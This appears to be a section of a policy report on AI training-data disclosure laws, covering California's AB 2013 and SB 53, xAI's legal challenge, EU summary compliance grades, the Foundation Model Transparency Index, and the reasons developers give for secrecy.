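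AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law's text, which lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, when it was collected, whether collection is ongoing, and when the developer first used it. A later law that tidied up the state's codes, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), left the topics unchanged.

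AB 2013 defines "train" broadly enough to include testing a system. Read literally, the law would also require a developer to describe the data in its benchmarks, though lawmakers may not have had benchmarks in mind. The developer still wouldn't have to publish a score or say how it ran the test.

Developers can satisfy AB 2013 with much less detail than the European form requires. OpenAI's California document covers its systems together, so it doesn't give separate collection dates for Astra. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the document puts the start of OpenAI's data collection at around 2018. In the EU summary for Astra, OpenAI dates its own crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI may have counted older material that it obtained later, but neither document explains the difference.

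AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

California's second law, SB 53, covers the release itself and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to publish a report, no later than the release, that lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

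SB 53 also requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how much outsiders were involved. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers can include the summary in a system card, so the law made part of an existing custom mandatory.

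SB 53 applies again whenever the developer releases a "substantially modified" version. If OpenAI changes a model's weights but keeps the old name, it may have to publish a new report, depending on how much has changed. The law also removes most of the discretion that OpenAI used over GPT-4.1, because coverage depends on computing power rather than on whether the company considers the model a frontier model. The total includes the computing power used for any earlier model it was built from, and a good model that took less would still be exempt.

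Under SB 53, large developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. The law has no such rule about false benchmark scores, though general laws against misleading advertising might apply to them.

### What the laws cover

Of the four things outsiders mostly learn from release documents, these laws cover two in part and largely ignore the other two:

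| | How recent the knowledge is | Whether it learns from use | Whether it can look things up | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Latest month of data collection | Use of user data, and any continued training | No | No |
| EU technical documentation | Information about training data, not public | Same | No specific duty | Evaluation methods and results for the most capable models, not public |
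| AB 2013 | Period of data collection | Whether collection is continuing | No | No scores or conditions |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Only a summary of tests for catastrophic risk |

Even the collection dates in the first column set only an upper limit on how recent a model's knowledge can be, and none of these laws requires a developer to publish a knowledge cutoff.

The form is about training, so the Commission chose not to require developers to describe search results or other text that a model receives during use, unless the model "actively learns" from it. Developers may mention such material voluntarily.

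### Challenges to the California laws

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in the last days of 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

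California answers that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product, which a state has more freedom to make companies disclose. It also points out that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so the law still applies.

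California's point about the missing secret is strong as long as developers can comply with descriptions as general as OpenAI's. But such general descriptions weaken the state's claim that the law informs consumers. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. If the court allows California to require no more than vague summaries, AB 2013 will survive but be of little use.

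The other threat is federal action. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state with the most to lose. An executive order can tell federal officials to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal one. Congress could override both California laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

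In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks. Such a bill could preserve the main purpose of SB 53 while ending AB 2013. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

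### How well companies comply in Europe

The EU keeps no register of summaries, so outsiders have to search for them. Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab, had found only five by 12 January 2026, none from the major developers. The lab had found 39 by early August, just after enforcement began, and had graded 38 of them. In early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80.

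The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, though companies also released many new models during the year. Several Chinese developers that had no known summary in August, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, now have at least one.

The list of missing summaries has also grown, from 20 models in August to 46, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some entries may not be violations, because one summary can cover several models if its content applies to all of them, and AIAL calls the list preliminary. In August, AIAL also said it planned to count closely related models separately, such as Sol and the smaller Luna, which would lengthen the list even if compliance got no worse.

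The lab grades each summary with 242 questions. Some measure transparency, meaning whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others measure usefulness, meaning whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. These are some of the grades from December:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
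| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades mostly went to small or open projects, which deserve credit but also had an easier task. Apertus used only public datasets, which a developer can name without breaking a contract or revealing a secret. OpenAI, Meta and xAI used all six kinds of source.

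The grades are a poor guide to how well a developer explains its knowledge cutoffs. Anthropic publishes more about its models' cutoffs than OpenAI does, but its Fable 5.1 has a slightly lower transparency grade than OpenAI's Astra.

The most serious fault in August was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. A newspaper therefore can't tell from the summary whether a company took its articles. Some companies, such as Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

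The documents were also hard to find, even for researchers who knew what to look for. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the pages about its models. Google used one document for a whole family of models, so readers couldn't tell which data went into which model.

Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody audits the answers, so a complete form can still be wrong. A developer also ticks the same box whether a source supplied nearly all of its data or a tiny part. The AI Office can now demand evidence, and the lab's page cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the office is investigating the summaries.

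### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of openness is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the source of the training data to how people use the finished model.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten companies scored between 12 and 54 in the index's first edition. The average was 37. It rose to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and many disclosed new information in the process. The average fell to 40 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

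The researchers conclude that the earlier progress has been reversed. The averages only partly support this, because the 2025 edition used new and stricter indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney). Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. If the four newcomers averaged 25, midway between the two lower groups, the other nine would have averaged about 47, and the newcomers would account for 7 of the 18 points lost. Stricter indicators must explain some of the other 11.

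Scores for individual companies are better evidence of a decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. That drop is much larger than the average and is hard to attribute entirely to the new indicators.

IBM had the highest score in 2025, but the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models as missing the summaries that EU rules require. IBM may have published the same information elsewhere, or the lab may have overlooked the documents.

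### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information, and this is a serious concern for training data. Choosing and combining data is expensive, and a rival who knew how a company had done it could save much of the cost. In its appeal, xAI argues that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That argument is plausible for an unusual private dataset, but much less so for Common Crawl, which nearly everyone uses.

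Security justifies some secrecy too. Somebody who knew which websites a developer crawls could plant misleading text there before the next crawl. Detailed results from a test of biological weapons knowledge might help people who want to build such weapons, and publishing any benchmark's questions makes it less useful. SB 53 sensibly lets a developer redact sensitive passages, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

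Companies rarely mention copyright as a reason for staying silent, although it is probably an important one. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The risk of such lawsuits explains this silence but doesn't justify it, since the European summary is meant partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in the xAI case. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that a few large companies control what the public can know about systems that affect much of what people read online. California adds that buyers need the information to compare products and see where biases might come from.

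More disclosure doesn't automatically give people information they can use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and finds that lawmakers have made little use of the research on which disclosures work. A shopper can act on the amount of salt in a soup, but few people can do anything with the fact that a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

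The case for secrecy is weakest for the facts that readers of release documents need most. A rival gains almost nothing from learning a model's knowledge cutoff, which Li and colleagues could estimate by quizzing the model. The harness, the reasoning effort and the number of questions behind a score are rarely secret, and some developers already publish them for some tests. A company that advertises a score is making a claim about its product, so asking it to state the test conditions is a smaller demand than asking it to disclose its training data. Yet lawmakers have mostly regulated disclosure of training data, where companies have the best reasons to resist and the summaries have so far been vague.
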